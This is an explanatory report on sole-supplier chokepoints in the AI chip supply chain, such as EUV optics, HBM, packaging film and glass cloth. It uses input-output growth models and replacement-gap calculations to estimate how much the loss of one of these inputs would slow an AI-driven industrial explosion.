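# Sole-supplier chokepoints in the compute supply chain as limits on an AI-driven industrial explosion

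## The industrial explosion and the ways a scarce input could slow it

An industrial explosion is accelerating growth in physical output that begins once AI and robots can build more factories and robots without human labour. Industrial economies today double their output every few decades, partly because an extra factory is of little use without extra workers, and workers cannot be manufactured. If machines did the workers' jobs, an economy could put most of its output back into machines, and output might double every year or so.

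All this machinery would run on computer chips, and chipmaking relies on equipment, materials and shipping routes that have few alternatives or none. A *chokepoint* is an input, plant or route that production depends on and that nobody can replace quickly. The narrowest kind is a *sole-supplier input*, which only one firm in the world can currently make to the required standard. How much such inputs would slow growth affects *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly the world moves from AI that can do human work to very large economic and military change. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that a two-year head start gives four times the production if output doubles every year. If output doubled every four years, the same head start would give only about 40 per cent more.

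### Three stages, and a different kind of explosion

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they present as a rough research note. In one stage, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work. They wear cameras and microphones so that AI can watch them and advise each one in real time, and AI also reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar guess at a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run firms and two from office workers moving into manual jobs, and they round the product down to about ten. The gain comes only once because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

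In the next stage, autonomous robot factories, robots and other machines take over physical work, including making more robots. No single robot copies itself. Instead, many factories together produce the parts and machines needed to build more of them. Forethought estimates that with present-day physical technology, the first doublings of the robot stock would take about a year each. It expects between one and five doublings before robots become cheap enough to make for the growth rate to double. If it takes three, the figure for the economy as a whole, and the growth rate rises in steps, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three eighteen months, and the three after that nine months. If technology stayed fixed, growth would be fast but would not accelerate.

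The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones. The evidence is an analogy with biology, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This analogy does little more than make doubling times of days or weeks conceivable. Today's chip supply chain matters most in the robot-factory stage, when the economy needs far more chips and still makes them roughly as it does now.

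An *intelligence explosion* is rapid, self-reinforcing progress in AI itself, and it need not involve factories. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by their time lags. AI can improve AI software, where the main delay is the three months or so needed to train a new model. It can improve chip designs and processes, which takes many months because existing plants must adopt the changes and produce a new stock of chips. Or AI and robots can build more chip plants, which takes years. A software-only explosion would run on chips already installed, so losing a supplier of chipmaking machines would not directly stop it. But that loss would hinder the construction of new chip plants, and therefore the industrial explosion.

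### How an AI chip is made

A chip is a set of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Grunewald and Phenicie, in *How AI Chips Are Made*, divide chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, and the designers fit their work to the manufacturing process of a particular *fab*, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A customer therefore cannot simply move a finished design to another fab. The OECD's *The Chip Landscape* reports that fabs can replace one another only to a limited extent, which can make any disruption worse.

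Fabrication starts with the wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon, typically 300 millimetres across. Specialist tools write the pattern for each layer onto a photomask, which works like a stencil. Inside the fab, machines coat the wafer with a material and then with a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the mask's pattern onto this chemical with ultraviolet light, and a developer opens gaps in it that match the pattern. Etching then removes the material beneath the gaps. Other tools implant substances that change the silicon's electrical behaviour, polish the surface and clean it. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer, for hundreds of steps. A fab needs an *EUV machine*, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light, to make the finest patterns, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells these machines. The *yield* is the percentage of chips without defects, and a fab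 raises it by running real wafers and studying the failures.

A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, or dies, and tests them. An AI processor also needs *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. Only three firms make it. For Nvidia's H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC combines one processor die with six memory stacks in a single package, using a technique called CoWoS. The packages go onto boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into data-centre racks with their own power and cooling. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's use of computing, assumes that the processor wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished product is sold, and that memory and packaging come in about eight weeks before the sale. A shortfall in wafers can therefore take most of a quarter to reach buyers.

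A chipmaker that loses a supplier first uses its stocks. *Inventory cover* is how long those stocks last at normal use. Meanwhile, the chipmaker looks for a *second source*, another supplier able to deliver the same input to the same standard. The new supplier must pass *qualification*, the testing a chipmaker does before it accepts a new supplier, material or machine in production. *Lead time* is the time from order to delivery, including time in the queue. If nobody else makes the input, the relevant measure is *rebuild time*, which is how long it takes to restore or recreate the lost capacity from a stated level of knowledge and equipment.

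### Disruption, capacity limit and delay

The word "bottleneck" can refer to three effects with very different consequences for growth. An economy whose output starts at 100 and doubles every year can illustrate each effect separately.

| Output after (years) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Disruption | 100 | 200 | 200 | 673 | 1,345 | 2,691 |
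| Capacity limit | 100 | 200 | 400 | 518 | 622 | 746 |
| Lead time | 100 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 566 | 1,131 |

A disruption lowers output for a time. Here an accident at the two-year mark halves output for six months. The machines survive, but the economy has only half as much to reinvest, so its capacity grows in those six months by as much as it normally would in three. Output then jumps back up and grows at the same rate as before, but it runs three months behind its old path, which leaves it about 16 per cent below where it would have been.

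A capacity limit caps the growth rate. Suppose that every unit of output needs a fixed amount of some input. In economists' terms, the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily other inputs can replace a scarce one, is zero. Suppose also that the supply of this input is enough for an output of 300 at the start and grows by 20 per cent a year. The limit has no effect for the first two years. Soon afterwards, output can grow only as fast as the input, doubling every 3.8 years. By year five the economy is less than a quarter of the size it would have reached without the limit, and the gap is still widening.

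Such a limit binds later when other buyers use more of the supply, because AI firms can outbid them. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor dies. AI firms could therefore double their use of these dies three times before the fabs had to expand, but could increase their use of packaging and memory only slightly before those suppliers had to do the same.

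A lead time delays growth, which then resumes. In the last row, the economy is using every machine of some essential kind by year two, and the next batch arrives eighteen months later. Output stays flat until then. After that, deliveries keep up with demand and output doubles yearly again, eighteen months behind where it would have been without the delay.

That clean result holds only if the wait happens once. If every new unit of capacity must wait τ years before it produces anything, the growth rate g solves

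g = g₀ · e^(−gτ),

where g₀ is the rate without the wait. For a one-year doubling time g₀ is 0.69, and a recurring wait of eighteen months brings g down to about 0.39, a doubling time of 1.8 years. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of US industry, where a two-year wait for buildings cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49 a year. Ordering early gets a buyer round a queue. It does nothing about the months in which a half-built plant ties up steel and machinery.

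A fire at a sole supplier can be either a disruption or a capacity limit. It is a disruption if the plant can be rebuilt in six months. If the knowledge of how to make the product is lost with the plant, the fire limits capacity until someone can recreate that knowledge.

### A small part of the economy, or the part that holds up the rest

Binder argues that chips would matter little. He uses *input-output tables*, official accounts of what industries buy from one another, to compute the *Von Neumann growth rate*, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. He gets a doubling time of about a year. On that path, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, data centres make up 0.5 per cent of output and robot manufacturing 1.4 per cent, while construction makes up nearly a fifth. If chips ran short, the economy could move resources into chipmaking with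 little effect on other industries. The small data-centre share, however, depends on the *worker-equivalent*, the amount of computing assumed to do the work of one full-time human worker. Binder takes his figure from an estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain, and the plausible range around that estimate spans a factor of ten thousand.

The reply is that an input's share of costs is a poor guide to how much output is lost without it. Spark plugs make up little of a car's cost, but the car does not run without them. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) develops a general version of this idea and argues that weak links restrain a growth explosion. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate until the vast majority of those links have been automated. In both papers, the weak links are mainly tasks that people still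 do, so the argument applies to lithography machines only if they prove as hard to replace as those people.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, gives a more concrete pessimistic forecast. Even with AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, and capable humanoid robots as well, the engineer expects advanced chip capacity to grow by only 17 to 18 per cent a year over the next two or three years, against 14 per cent without them. The doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four. Fabs are already almost fully automated, apart from maintenance and repair. A wafer can take months to pass through one, and bringing a leading-edge process to a good yield has historically taken a year or two. Makers of fab equipment also have to wait for parts from their own specialised suppliers.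 The engineer calls the final figure a guess. The short forecast period also explains much of the small increase, because a fab takes two to four years to build, by the same account, and most of what can open within three years is already under way.

The two sides had a brief exchange in the comments under *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One reader thought that doubling the output of cutting-edge chips every year might well be the main bottleneck, but still expected a pretty fast industrial explosion. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that his calculation describes an economy already arranged for growth, in which a chip industry with long lead times can simply be larger. He granted that he had not looked into semiconductors in detail and that a limit could be hidden within a larger sector of his data. They disagree about whether more spending buys more of the scarce input soon enough. If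 it does, the cost share is the right measure; otherwise, the growth rate of the input's supply is what matters, however little the input costs.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed an industrial explosion, so all the evidence is indirect. Supplier surveys show which inputs have only one or a few makers, but not how long a replacement would take. Input-output models estimate how fast a whole industrial system could copy itself, but they average over thousands of products and so miss the effect of lacking a single machine. Economic theory identifies the conditions under which a tiny input can hold back everything else. Measurements are needed to determine whether lithography or memory meets those conditions.

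Some evidence exists on how much a scarce input slows production. Statistical studies of supply shocks measure how far output fell when inputs suddenly disappeared, mostly over months and in economies growing by a few per cent a year. Histories of failed plants and closed trade routes add details that averages omit, such as how long repairs took and what people improvised in the meantime, but historians seldom study typical cases. The production records of the AI boom come closest to a direct test because they cover chipmakers expanding under enormous demand, though those chipmakers relied on human workers.

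This last difference also affects estimates of how long it would take to build a second source, and forecasts of takeoff speed that start from today's hardware growth. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt attribute the limit on AI chip capacity up to 2034 to a shortage of skilled people. AI that can do human work would relieve that shortage, but it would not shorten the months a wafer spends in the fab.

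## Supplier surveys: where the compute supply chain depends on one or a few firms

Estimating how long a lost input would hold up chip production starts with finding out who makes it. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer* is a useful public starting point. This online map shows how firms produce advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. It breaks production into stages, processes and inputs, and for most inputs it gives each supplying country's market share. An input is shaded darkest if firms from a single country hold more than 75 per cent of the market. *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*, also from the Observatory, reports that the July 2025 update replaced 2019 figures with 2024 ones where possible and added the shares of individual companies.

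Many inputs besides EUV machines also come from one or a few firms. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* uses the older edition, with data from around 2021, to identify some that rarely make the news. Two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96 per cent of the tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals for advanced lithography. Austria's EV Group made 83 per cent of the machines that align and bond wafers. Three American firms made 90 per cent of the tools for rapid heat treatment, which a fab needs at several steps.

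### From the lithography machine to the glass cloth

ASML does all its manufacturing at nine sites in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. It warns in its *Strategic report* for 2025 that it may have no alternative capacity if a major disruption hits these sites. ASML also has about 5,100 suppliers. The most important is the German firm Zeiss SMT, the sole supplier of the lenses, mirrors and other optics in its machines. EUV machines use mirrors because almost every material absorbs EUV light, and ASML describes mirrors with more than 100 precisely engineered layers. Zeiss's capacity limits how many machines ASML can build. If Zeiss could not produce for a long period, ASML expects that it would "effectively cease to be able to conduct our business". Another German firm, Trumpf, makes the laser that heats droplets of tin until they emit EUV light. heise online's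 *Lithography systems* names Zeiss and Trumpf as suppliers on which ASML's growth depends.

A chipmaker without EUV can use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have a longer wavelength, and build up a fine pattern in several exposures. China's SMIC has reportedly made 7-nanometre chips this way, although Deloitte describes the method as much slower and more expensive. DUV also depends largely on the same suppliers. In Lin's data, Nikon had 9 per cent of the market for the most advanced DUV machines and ASML had the rest, and ASML gets its DUV optics from Zeiss too. A long stoppage at Zeiss would therefore cut off the supply of new EUV machines and most new advanced DUV machines.

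Photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical, comes from a larger group of firms. The top six producers held about 84.6 per cent of the market in 2024, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Photoresists Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032*, but this figure covers chip photoresists of every type, so it is weak evidence about EUV resists. Advanced resists are not interchangeable, as Knowledge Sourcing's *Photoresist chemicals market* notes, so a given fab has fewer than six usable sources. Other materials come from fewer places. Two Japanese firms, Hoya and AGC, make most of the blank plates for EUV photomasks. Wafer-makers melt silicon in crucibles of very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina.

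Three companies make leading-edge processors: TSMC, Samsung and Intel. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors, and Samsung and Intel could not quickly take over that work because the designs are fitted to TSMC's process. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also has three makers. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of the HBM market at half in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung had 15 per cent. Samsung's share has since more than doubled, so buyers can evidently shift large orders between HBM makers that already have plants and a working product.

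The processor and its memory sit on a *substrate*, a small board whose thin layers of wiring connect them to the main circuit board. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes the film that insulates these layers. It reportedly has over 95 per cent of the market and produces the film at two sites. TrendForce's *Ajinomoto Boosts Chip Materials Business With ¥1.2B Land Buy for 2032 Plant* (2026) reports that construction of a third will start in 2028 and production in 2032. The company's president has suggested that the plant could open earlier if customers need it, according to Digital Today's *Ajinomoto plans major capacity expansion as demand surges for ABF material*. Ajinomoto also planned to raise its capacity by 50 per cent by 2030 (TrendForce, 2025). Counterpoint Research's *From T Glass Crisis Capacity Erosion The Multi Year Substrate Shortage* estimates that an advanced AI chip uses roughly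 ten times as much film as a PC chip, so Ajinomoto may need the extra capacity.

The core of the substrate contains a woven glass cloth that keeps it flat as the chip heats up. Ordinary glass expands too much for large AI packages, so substrate makers use a low-expansion type called T-glass, and the Japanese firm Nittobo makes about 90 per cent of it. T-glass is already in short supply. Tom's Hardware's *Shortages of crucial chip packaging material threatens AI accelerator supply chains* reports price rises of 20 to 30 per cent, and lead times of over 20 weeks for laminates made with such cloth, up from the usual 8 to 10. Nittobo is tripling capacity at its Fukushima plant, but the extra cloth will not reach the market until mid-2027.

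Rivals are trying to enter. Taiwan Glass has a low-expansion certification and has committed money to expand from four high-grade production lines to twelve, according to the trade news service CENS. But Tom's Hardware lists it among several firms whose yields remain too low for them to matter much. A firm can make a good sample long before it can make good cloth in volume. Asahi Kasei announced its entry in April 2026, but two months later DIGITIMES still expected shortages of high-end cloth to last through 2027. Other materials are further off. Cloth made from pure quartz performs better, but it was still in laboratory trials when TrendForce described it, and it is so hard that it is difficult to drill well. Substrates with a solid glass core might not need the cloth, and SEMI (2026), the chip equipment industry's association, starts its growth forecast for them in 2028.

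For gases, fabs depend on particular regions rather than on a firm with secret know-how. Qatar has supplied much of the helium that chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and China import. When instability in the Strait of Hormuz threatened this supply, they bought more from the United States, and Qatar's share fell below 50 per cent, according to SemiAnalysis' *Chipbook* (2026). Several countries can purify neon, which DUV lasers need. Large transformers and gas turbines, which supply fabs and data centres with power, are a lead-time problem rather than a sole-supplier one, because buyers can choose among several manufacturers but may wait a long time for delivery.

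| Input | Main suppliers and share | Sites or location | Alternatives | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | Nine places in five countries, for all ASML products | DUV machines with several exposures | ASML; Lin |
| Optics for ASML's machines | Zeiss SMT, 100% | A limited number of plants | No other supplier to ASML | ASML |
| Wafer-coating tools for advanced lithography | Screen and Tokyo Electron, 96% (about 2021) | Japanese firms | Less advanced tools from Germany, China and South Korea | Lin |
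| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (2026) | Two South Korean firms and one American | The other two makers | Counterpoint Research |
| Packaging film | Ajinomoto, over 95% | Two sites in Japan; a third due in 2032 | Rival films seeking qualification | TrendForce |
| Low-expansion glass cloth | Nittobo, about 90% | Fukushima, with yarn also from Taiwan | Several entrants, many with low yields | Tom's Hardware |
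| Helium for East Asian fabs | Qatar, under 50% of imports (2026) | Exports pass through the Strait of Hormuz | US suppliers | SemiAnalysis |

### Why one firm ends up with the market

Many of these markets are small compared with the industry that relies on them. Deloitte predicted that firms would spend at least $30 billion in 2026 on a group of critical tools and software that support an AI chip market of about $300 billion. The markets for materials are smaller still. Sales of all lithography materials came to $4.74 billion in 2024, according to Semiconductor Digest, and GII's *ABF(味之素增材膜)* put the whole market for Ajinomoto's type of film at $514 million. A new entrant would have to recover the cost of a plant from a fraction of such a market. A second maker of ASML's optics would be in a worse position because it would have essentially one customer. ASML accordingly describes multiple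 sources for EUV parts as often "economically impractical".

This obstacle shrinks as AI demand grows. Ajinomoto's electronic materials business now earns an operating margin above 50 per cent, and Bank of America expects Nittobo's to approach 48 per cent by 2028. Margins this high attract competitors, and Asahi Kasei's entry is consistent with this. In an industrial explosion, the market for film or glass cloth would be many times larger again, so a second plant would be easy to justify.

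Firms cannot quickly buy the know-how, because much of it is *tacit knowledge*, which skilled people have but cannot fully write down. To make T-glass, a firm must melt silica-rich glass at 1,600 to 1,700°C, spin it into yarn and weave the yarn into an extremely thin cloth. Nittobo has its own glass recipe and melting method, and competitors have struggled to copy the process even though they know roughly what it involves. Engineers with the expertise ASML needs are also scarce, and other industries do not usually have them.

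Buyers also have good reasons to stay with a supplier whose product works. A fault in a cheap film can ruin an expensive processor, so a small discount is not worth the risk or the months of testing. Chipmakers are even more closely tied to the suppliers of their machines. Graham, Dani and Gregoriou (2026) describe in *Strategic bottlenecks in the semiconductor industry supply chain* how Lam Research, an American maker of etching tools, develops its process recipes together with the customer's production line. A chipmaker that switched would have to qualify the new tool and tune the process again.

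Buyers often help to create their single suppliers. ASML and Zeiss developed the EUV mirrors together over many years, and Ajinomoto is now working with its end users on films for larger AI substrates. By the time such a product is ready for sale, the supplier that helped develop it is the only firm that can make it. ASML calls its usual policy "single sourcing, dual competence". This seems to mean that one firm supplies a part while a second keeps some of the skills needed to make it. ASML would still have only one supplier for the part, but could bring in a second one sooner.

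### Suppliers that rivals have in common

Graham and colleagues tried to find the industry's bottleneck firms mathematically. They drew a network of 122 firms and 140 supply links from a Bloomberg database and calculated the *betweenness centrality* of each firm, which measures how often it lies on the shortest route between two others. For a firm v it is

C(v) = Σ σₛₜ(v) / σₛₜ,

where σₛₜ is the number of shortest routes from firm s to firm t, σₛₜ(v) is the number of those that pass through v, and the sum runs over all pairs. TSMC came first with 4,850. ASML scored 1,201, the lowest of the eight firms they chose to study, behind three makers of chip-design software. The eight are partly a matter of judgement: the statistical cut-off gave fifteen firms, and the researchers saw a sharper break after the eighth.

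ASML's low score shows a limit of centrality, which measures how many routes run through a firm. A monopolist with few trading partners can score poorly even if nobody could do without it. The second half of the study comes closer to assessing how hard a supplier is to replace. It adapts the Kraljic matrix, a purchasing tool from 1983 that sorts what a company buys by its effect on profit and the risk to its supply. In the original matrix, a "bottleneck" item, such as packaging film, has little effect on profit but a high supply risk. Graham and colleagues reversed the matrix to show how much customers depend on each supplier and how much profit the relationship brings. In this version, ASML and TSMC rank as strategic, while Cadence and Synopsys, two of the software firms that scored higher than ASML on centrality, rank as non-critical.

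Neither half covers the smaller companies further up the chain. Bloomberg's data covers major listed chip firms, and the study acknowledges that it leaves out second-tier and deeper suppliers. Zeiss SMT is not listed. Ajinomoto is, but electronic materials bring in only 6 per cent of its sales, so an investor would classify it as a food company. The *Supply Chain Explorer* assigns each company to the country of its ultimate parent and does not record where its plants are or how much they can make. ASML's factories in San Diego and Tainan therefore count as Dutch, and the map cannot show whether two competing suppliers have plants beside the same river.

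Buying from two firms offers less protection when both depend on the same supplier. Ibiden, Shinko Electric and AT&S compete to make substrates for Intel, AMD and Nvidia, but all three use film from Ajinomoto's Kawasaki plant, according to PolicyRisk's *Ajinomoto Fine-Techno Kawasaki Production Facility*. Suppose that each of two substrate makers has a 5 per cent chance of stopping production in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that both stop is 0.25 per cent. If both also need film from a single maker that has a 2 per cent chance of stopping, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.2 per cent, nine times as high, even though the buyer's own list of suppliers is the same.

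Nvidia has gone directly to upstream suppliers such as Nittobo to secure capacity, according to an analyst at the research firm Yole Group. He told Tom's Hardware that he had never seen an end customer do so in this part of the chain, and that he expected similar shortages in copper foil, solder mask and laminates.

### From market share to the replacement gap

A high market share does not prove that an input is irreplaceable. In Lin's data, Japanese firms made 88 per cent of wafer handlers, the machines that move wafers, but the Explorer describes these machines as relatively simple, and firms in the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make them. Market shares also reflect what buyers chose when every supplier was available. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that when export controls removed some of those choices, Chinese toolmakers gained ground in etching,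 deposition and polishing between 2019 and 2024, but lithography remained a serious constraint. The effects of the controls give rough evidence of which tools a determined country could begin to replace within five years.

Market share still matters because it determines how far the remaining suppliers must expand. If a supplier with share s disappears and its rivals are already running at full capacity, they must multiply their output by 1/(1 − s) to replace the lost supply. If SK Hynix, with half the HBM market, disappeared, the other two makers would have to double their output. Nittobo's rivals would need a tenfold increase, or a little over three doublings, to replace its 90 per cent share of the glass cloth. Ajinomoto's would need a twentyfold increase, or a little over four doublings, to replace its 95 per cent share of the film. The higher share adds only one doubling, and the time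 each doubling takes can easily matter more.

A simple test puts these considerations together:

replacement gap = time to replace the input − inventory cover.

If the result is zero or less, stocks last until the new supply arrives. The time to replace must include qualification, because a fab cannot use untested film. If only half the supply is lost, the same stocks last twice as long, provided firms share them.

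For machines, inventory cover depends on whether the buyer wants to maintain production or expand it. A fab that loses its supplier of wafer handlers can keep producing for years with the handlers it owns, but a fab still under construction has none. HBM gives no such protection, because every new AI processor needs its own memory.

The table compares the loss of all Japanese makers of wafer handlers with the loss of both South Korean makers of HBM. The shares are real, but the times are assumptions chosen to show the method. The remaining makers of handlers would have to grow about eightfold, which takes two years if output doubles every eight months. Micron would have to expand its HBM output more than fivefold. Three years is optimistic for that expansion, since a single fab can take that long to build.

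| | Wafer handlers | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lost suppliers | 88% | 83% |
| Time to replace | 24 months | 36 months |
| Cover for existing production | 60 months (machines already installed) | 2 months |
| Gap for existing production | None | 34 months |
| Cover for new capacity | 3 months | 2 months |
| Gap for new capacity | 21 months | 34 months |

HBM is far worse than handlers for existing production and clearly worse for expansion when measured by replacement gap, although handlers look slightly more dangerous by share. The replacement-gap ranking holds under large changes in the assumptions, since handlers would have to take more than five years to replace before their loss affected a running fab at all.

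As with handlers, the installed EUV machines would keep running if deliveries stopped. But ASML has no rivals that could expand, so the gap for new capacity would last almost the whole rebuild time. Graham and colleagues note that the installed machines also need proprietary software and specialised field engineers. If that service stopped too, the machines would keep producing only for as long as they could run without repair, rather than for their full working life.

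Stocks of the materials that production uses up run out sooner when production grows fast. Firms usually state these stocks in months of current use, but in a growing economy, use rises as the stock runs down. At a continuous growth rate g, a stock equal to I years of current use lasts ln(1 + gI)/g years. If the economy doubles every year, g is about 0.69, and a year's stock of film or helium would last about nine months.

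## Input-output models of an industry that copies itself

A gap in supply reduces output more when the economy would otherwise have been growing fast. If output would have doubled every year, a 21-month standstill, the gap calculated above for new wafer handlers, leaves it 3.4 times smaller than it could have been. The most detailed estimates of how fast output would grow without such gaps come from input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s.

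The method starts with a survey in which the US Census Bureau asks businesses every five years what they buy and from whom. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assembles the answers into tables. An entry might record how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and was off by only a couple of percentage points. This is good evidence that the mix of inputs each industry uses stays stable over a few years of ordinary growth, but it doesn't show that the mix would stay stable in an economy that doubles every year.

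### A two-sector economy

A simple example is an economy that makes only steel and machines. Making a dollar's worth of steel uses up 20 cents' worth of steel. Making a dollar's worth of machines uses up 40 cents' worth of steel and 10 cents' worth of machine parts. Both industries also need equipment that lasts. A steelworks needs a dollar's worth of machines for every dollar of steel it makes in a year, and a machine factory needs 50 cents' worth for every dollar of machines it makes in a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

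If this economy makes $50 of steel and $100 of machines a year, the output goes to these uses:

| Use of a year's output | Steel | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Used up in making steel | $10 | $0 |
| Used up in making machines | $40 | $10 |
| Replacing worn-out machines | $0 | $10 |
| New capacity | $0 | $80 |
| Total | $50 | $100 |

The two industries together own $100 worth of machines and add $80 worth a year. Capacity therefore grows at a rate of 0.8 a year, and the doubling time is 0.69/0.8 years, or just over ten months.

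The growth rate depends on the mix of industries. Suppose the same economy made $100 of each good. It would own $150 of machines, and $40 of its steel would have no use. After parts and replacements, it would have $75 of machines left for expansion, so its stock of machines would grow at only 0.5 a year. It could still reach 0.8, but only after putting most of its new machines into machine factories.

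### The growth rate as an eigenvalue

A real economy has hundreds of industries, so the bookkeeping needs matrices. Each matrix has a row for every good and a column for every industry that uses it. Matrix A holds the materials that an industry uses up per dollar of output. Matrix B holds the capital it must own per dollar of annual output. Matrix D holds the capital it must replace each year, again per dollar of output. In the example they are:

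| | A: steel | A: machines | B: steel | B: machines | D: steel | D: machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel needed | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Machines needed | 0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Let x be the list of every industry's output. If the economy reinvests everything and all industries grow at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Output covers materials, replacements and new capital, with nothing left over. Rearranging gives

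Kx = (1/g)x, where K = (I − A − D)⁻¹B

and I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of K is a mix of outputs that K scales up or down without changing its proportions, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The largest eigenvalue is 1/g, and its eigenvector is the mix of industries that can sustain this growth. In the example, K has the rows (0.625, 0.3125) and (1.25, 0.625). Its largest eigenvalue is 1.25, which gives g = 0.8, and the eigenvector is one part steel to two parts machines, as in the first table. This g is the von Neumann growth rate, after the mathematician John von Neumann, and no steady path can beat it with the same production methods.

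Each column lists the fixed amount of each input that an industry needs per unit of output, so an industry that completely lost one input would have to stop. But no shortage arises in the calculation. It solves for the path on which every industry's capacity grows at rate g, and it assumes that every industry can follow that path if it gets enough materials and capital.

### Binder's estimate for the United States

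Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* applies this method to 398 sectors of the US economy in 2017. For matrix B, Binder takes each industry's stock of equipment and buildings from BEA accounts and works out which sector makes each of about 60 asset types. He adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on, which raises the total stock from about $27 trillion to about $34 trillion.

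If labour were free, this economy could grow by 0.61 a year with plants running as they do now. Many plants work one shift a day, so Binder also calculates rates for more intensive use. At *emergency utilisation*, plants run day and night, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance, and the rate rises to 0.85. With no stops, it would be 1.38. He expects a robot economy to fall between 0.85 and 1.38.

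Binder adds a robot sector and a compute sector to account for the cost of AI labour, which is low but not zero. A robot body costs $30,000 in his central case. It works almost continuously, so it replaces about four full-time workers. He uses Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 1 PFLOP/s, or a million billion operations per second, is plausibly enough for an AI to do the work of a human brain. A person works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so replacing one worker takes 0.23 PFLOP/s of continuous computing. A server with eight GPUs, the processors that run most AI, delivers about 30 PFLOP/s and can therefore replace about 130 workers. Including its share of the building, cooling and power supply, the server costs about $425,000, or about $3,300 per worker.

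At these prices, labour costs reduce growth at emergency utilisation only from 0.85 to 0.79. Binder later wrote that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect the growth rate significantly. But in Part 1's table, a tenfold increase lowers the rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time from about ten and a half months to a year and a half. Computing costs could be higher still. Carlsmith's range spans a factor of ten thousand, so if his central figure lies in the middle, the top end is a hundred times higher. In the comments, djbinder agreed that a thousandfold higher computing cost could slow growth strongly, but he expected falling costs to remove this drag before long.

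Binder then lowers his growth estimate in two more ways. Faster growth forces miners into poorer deposits, so he doubles the capital that mining and fossil fuel extraction need. He also assumes that new structures take an average of six months to come into use, and new equipment one month.

| Growth rate per year | Current use | Full capacity | Emergency | No stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
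| With robot and compute costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier extraction | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With waiting times | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The main estimate is a growth rate of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of 1.2 years. If people consume the share of output that a standard economic model of saving suggests, the doubling time rises to about 2.2 years.

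Energy is the weakest part of this estimate. Binder estimates that building enough capital to quadruple the economy would largely exhaust the world's oil. Even before accounting for waiting times, an economy that ran entirely on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would grow at 0.45 a year, and a nuclear one at 0.50, both below the headline figure. Binder also repeated the free-labour calculation with coarser tables for 18 industrial countries and found broadly similar rates, after excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems in their data.

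The mix of industries on this path is very different from today's. Machinery rises from 1.1 to 17.1 per cent of output, primary metals from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent and electronics from 1.1 to 6.4 per cent. The total growth factor for electronics during the changeover therefore has to be about six times that of the whole economy. Electronics can grow at the common rate only afterwards.

### Davidson and Hadshar's shorter route to one year

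Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar doubling time with two much simpler calculations, which Forethought published a year before Binder's series. In one, they divide the value of US manufacturers' physical capital by the value those manufacturers add in a year. The ratio for 2022 was about two, so a factory system that made only more factories would need roughly two years to reproduce its value. They leave out the cost of labour, but think the gain from running factories day and night will outweigh it. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, and they estimate about one year or less.

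This ratio is a one-sector version of the von Neumann calculation. It is slightly too pessimistic in one respect, because new factories can start producing before the full two years are up. With continuous reinvestment, a growth rate of 50% a year gives a doubling time of 1.4 years. But the ratio also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to expand along with the factories, which makes it too optimistic in that respect.

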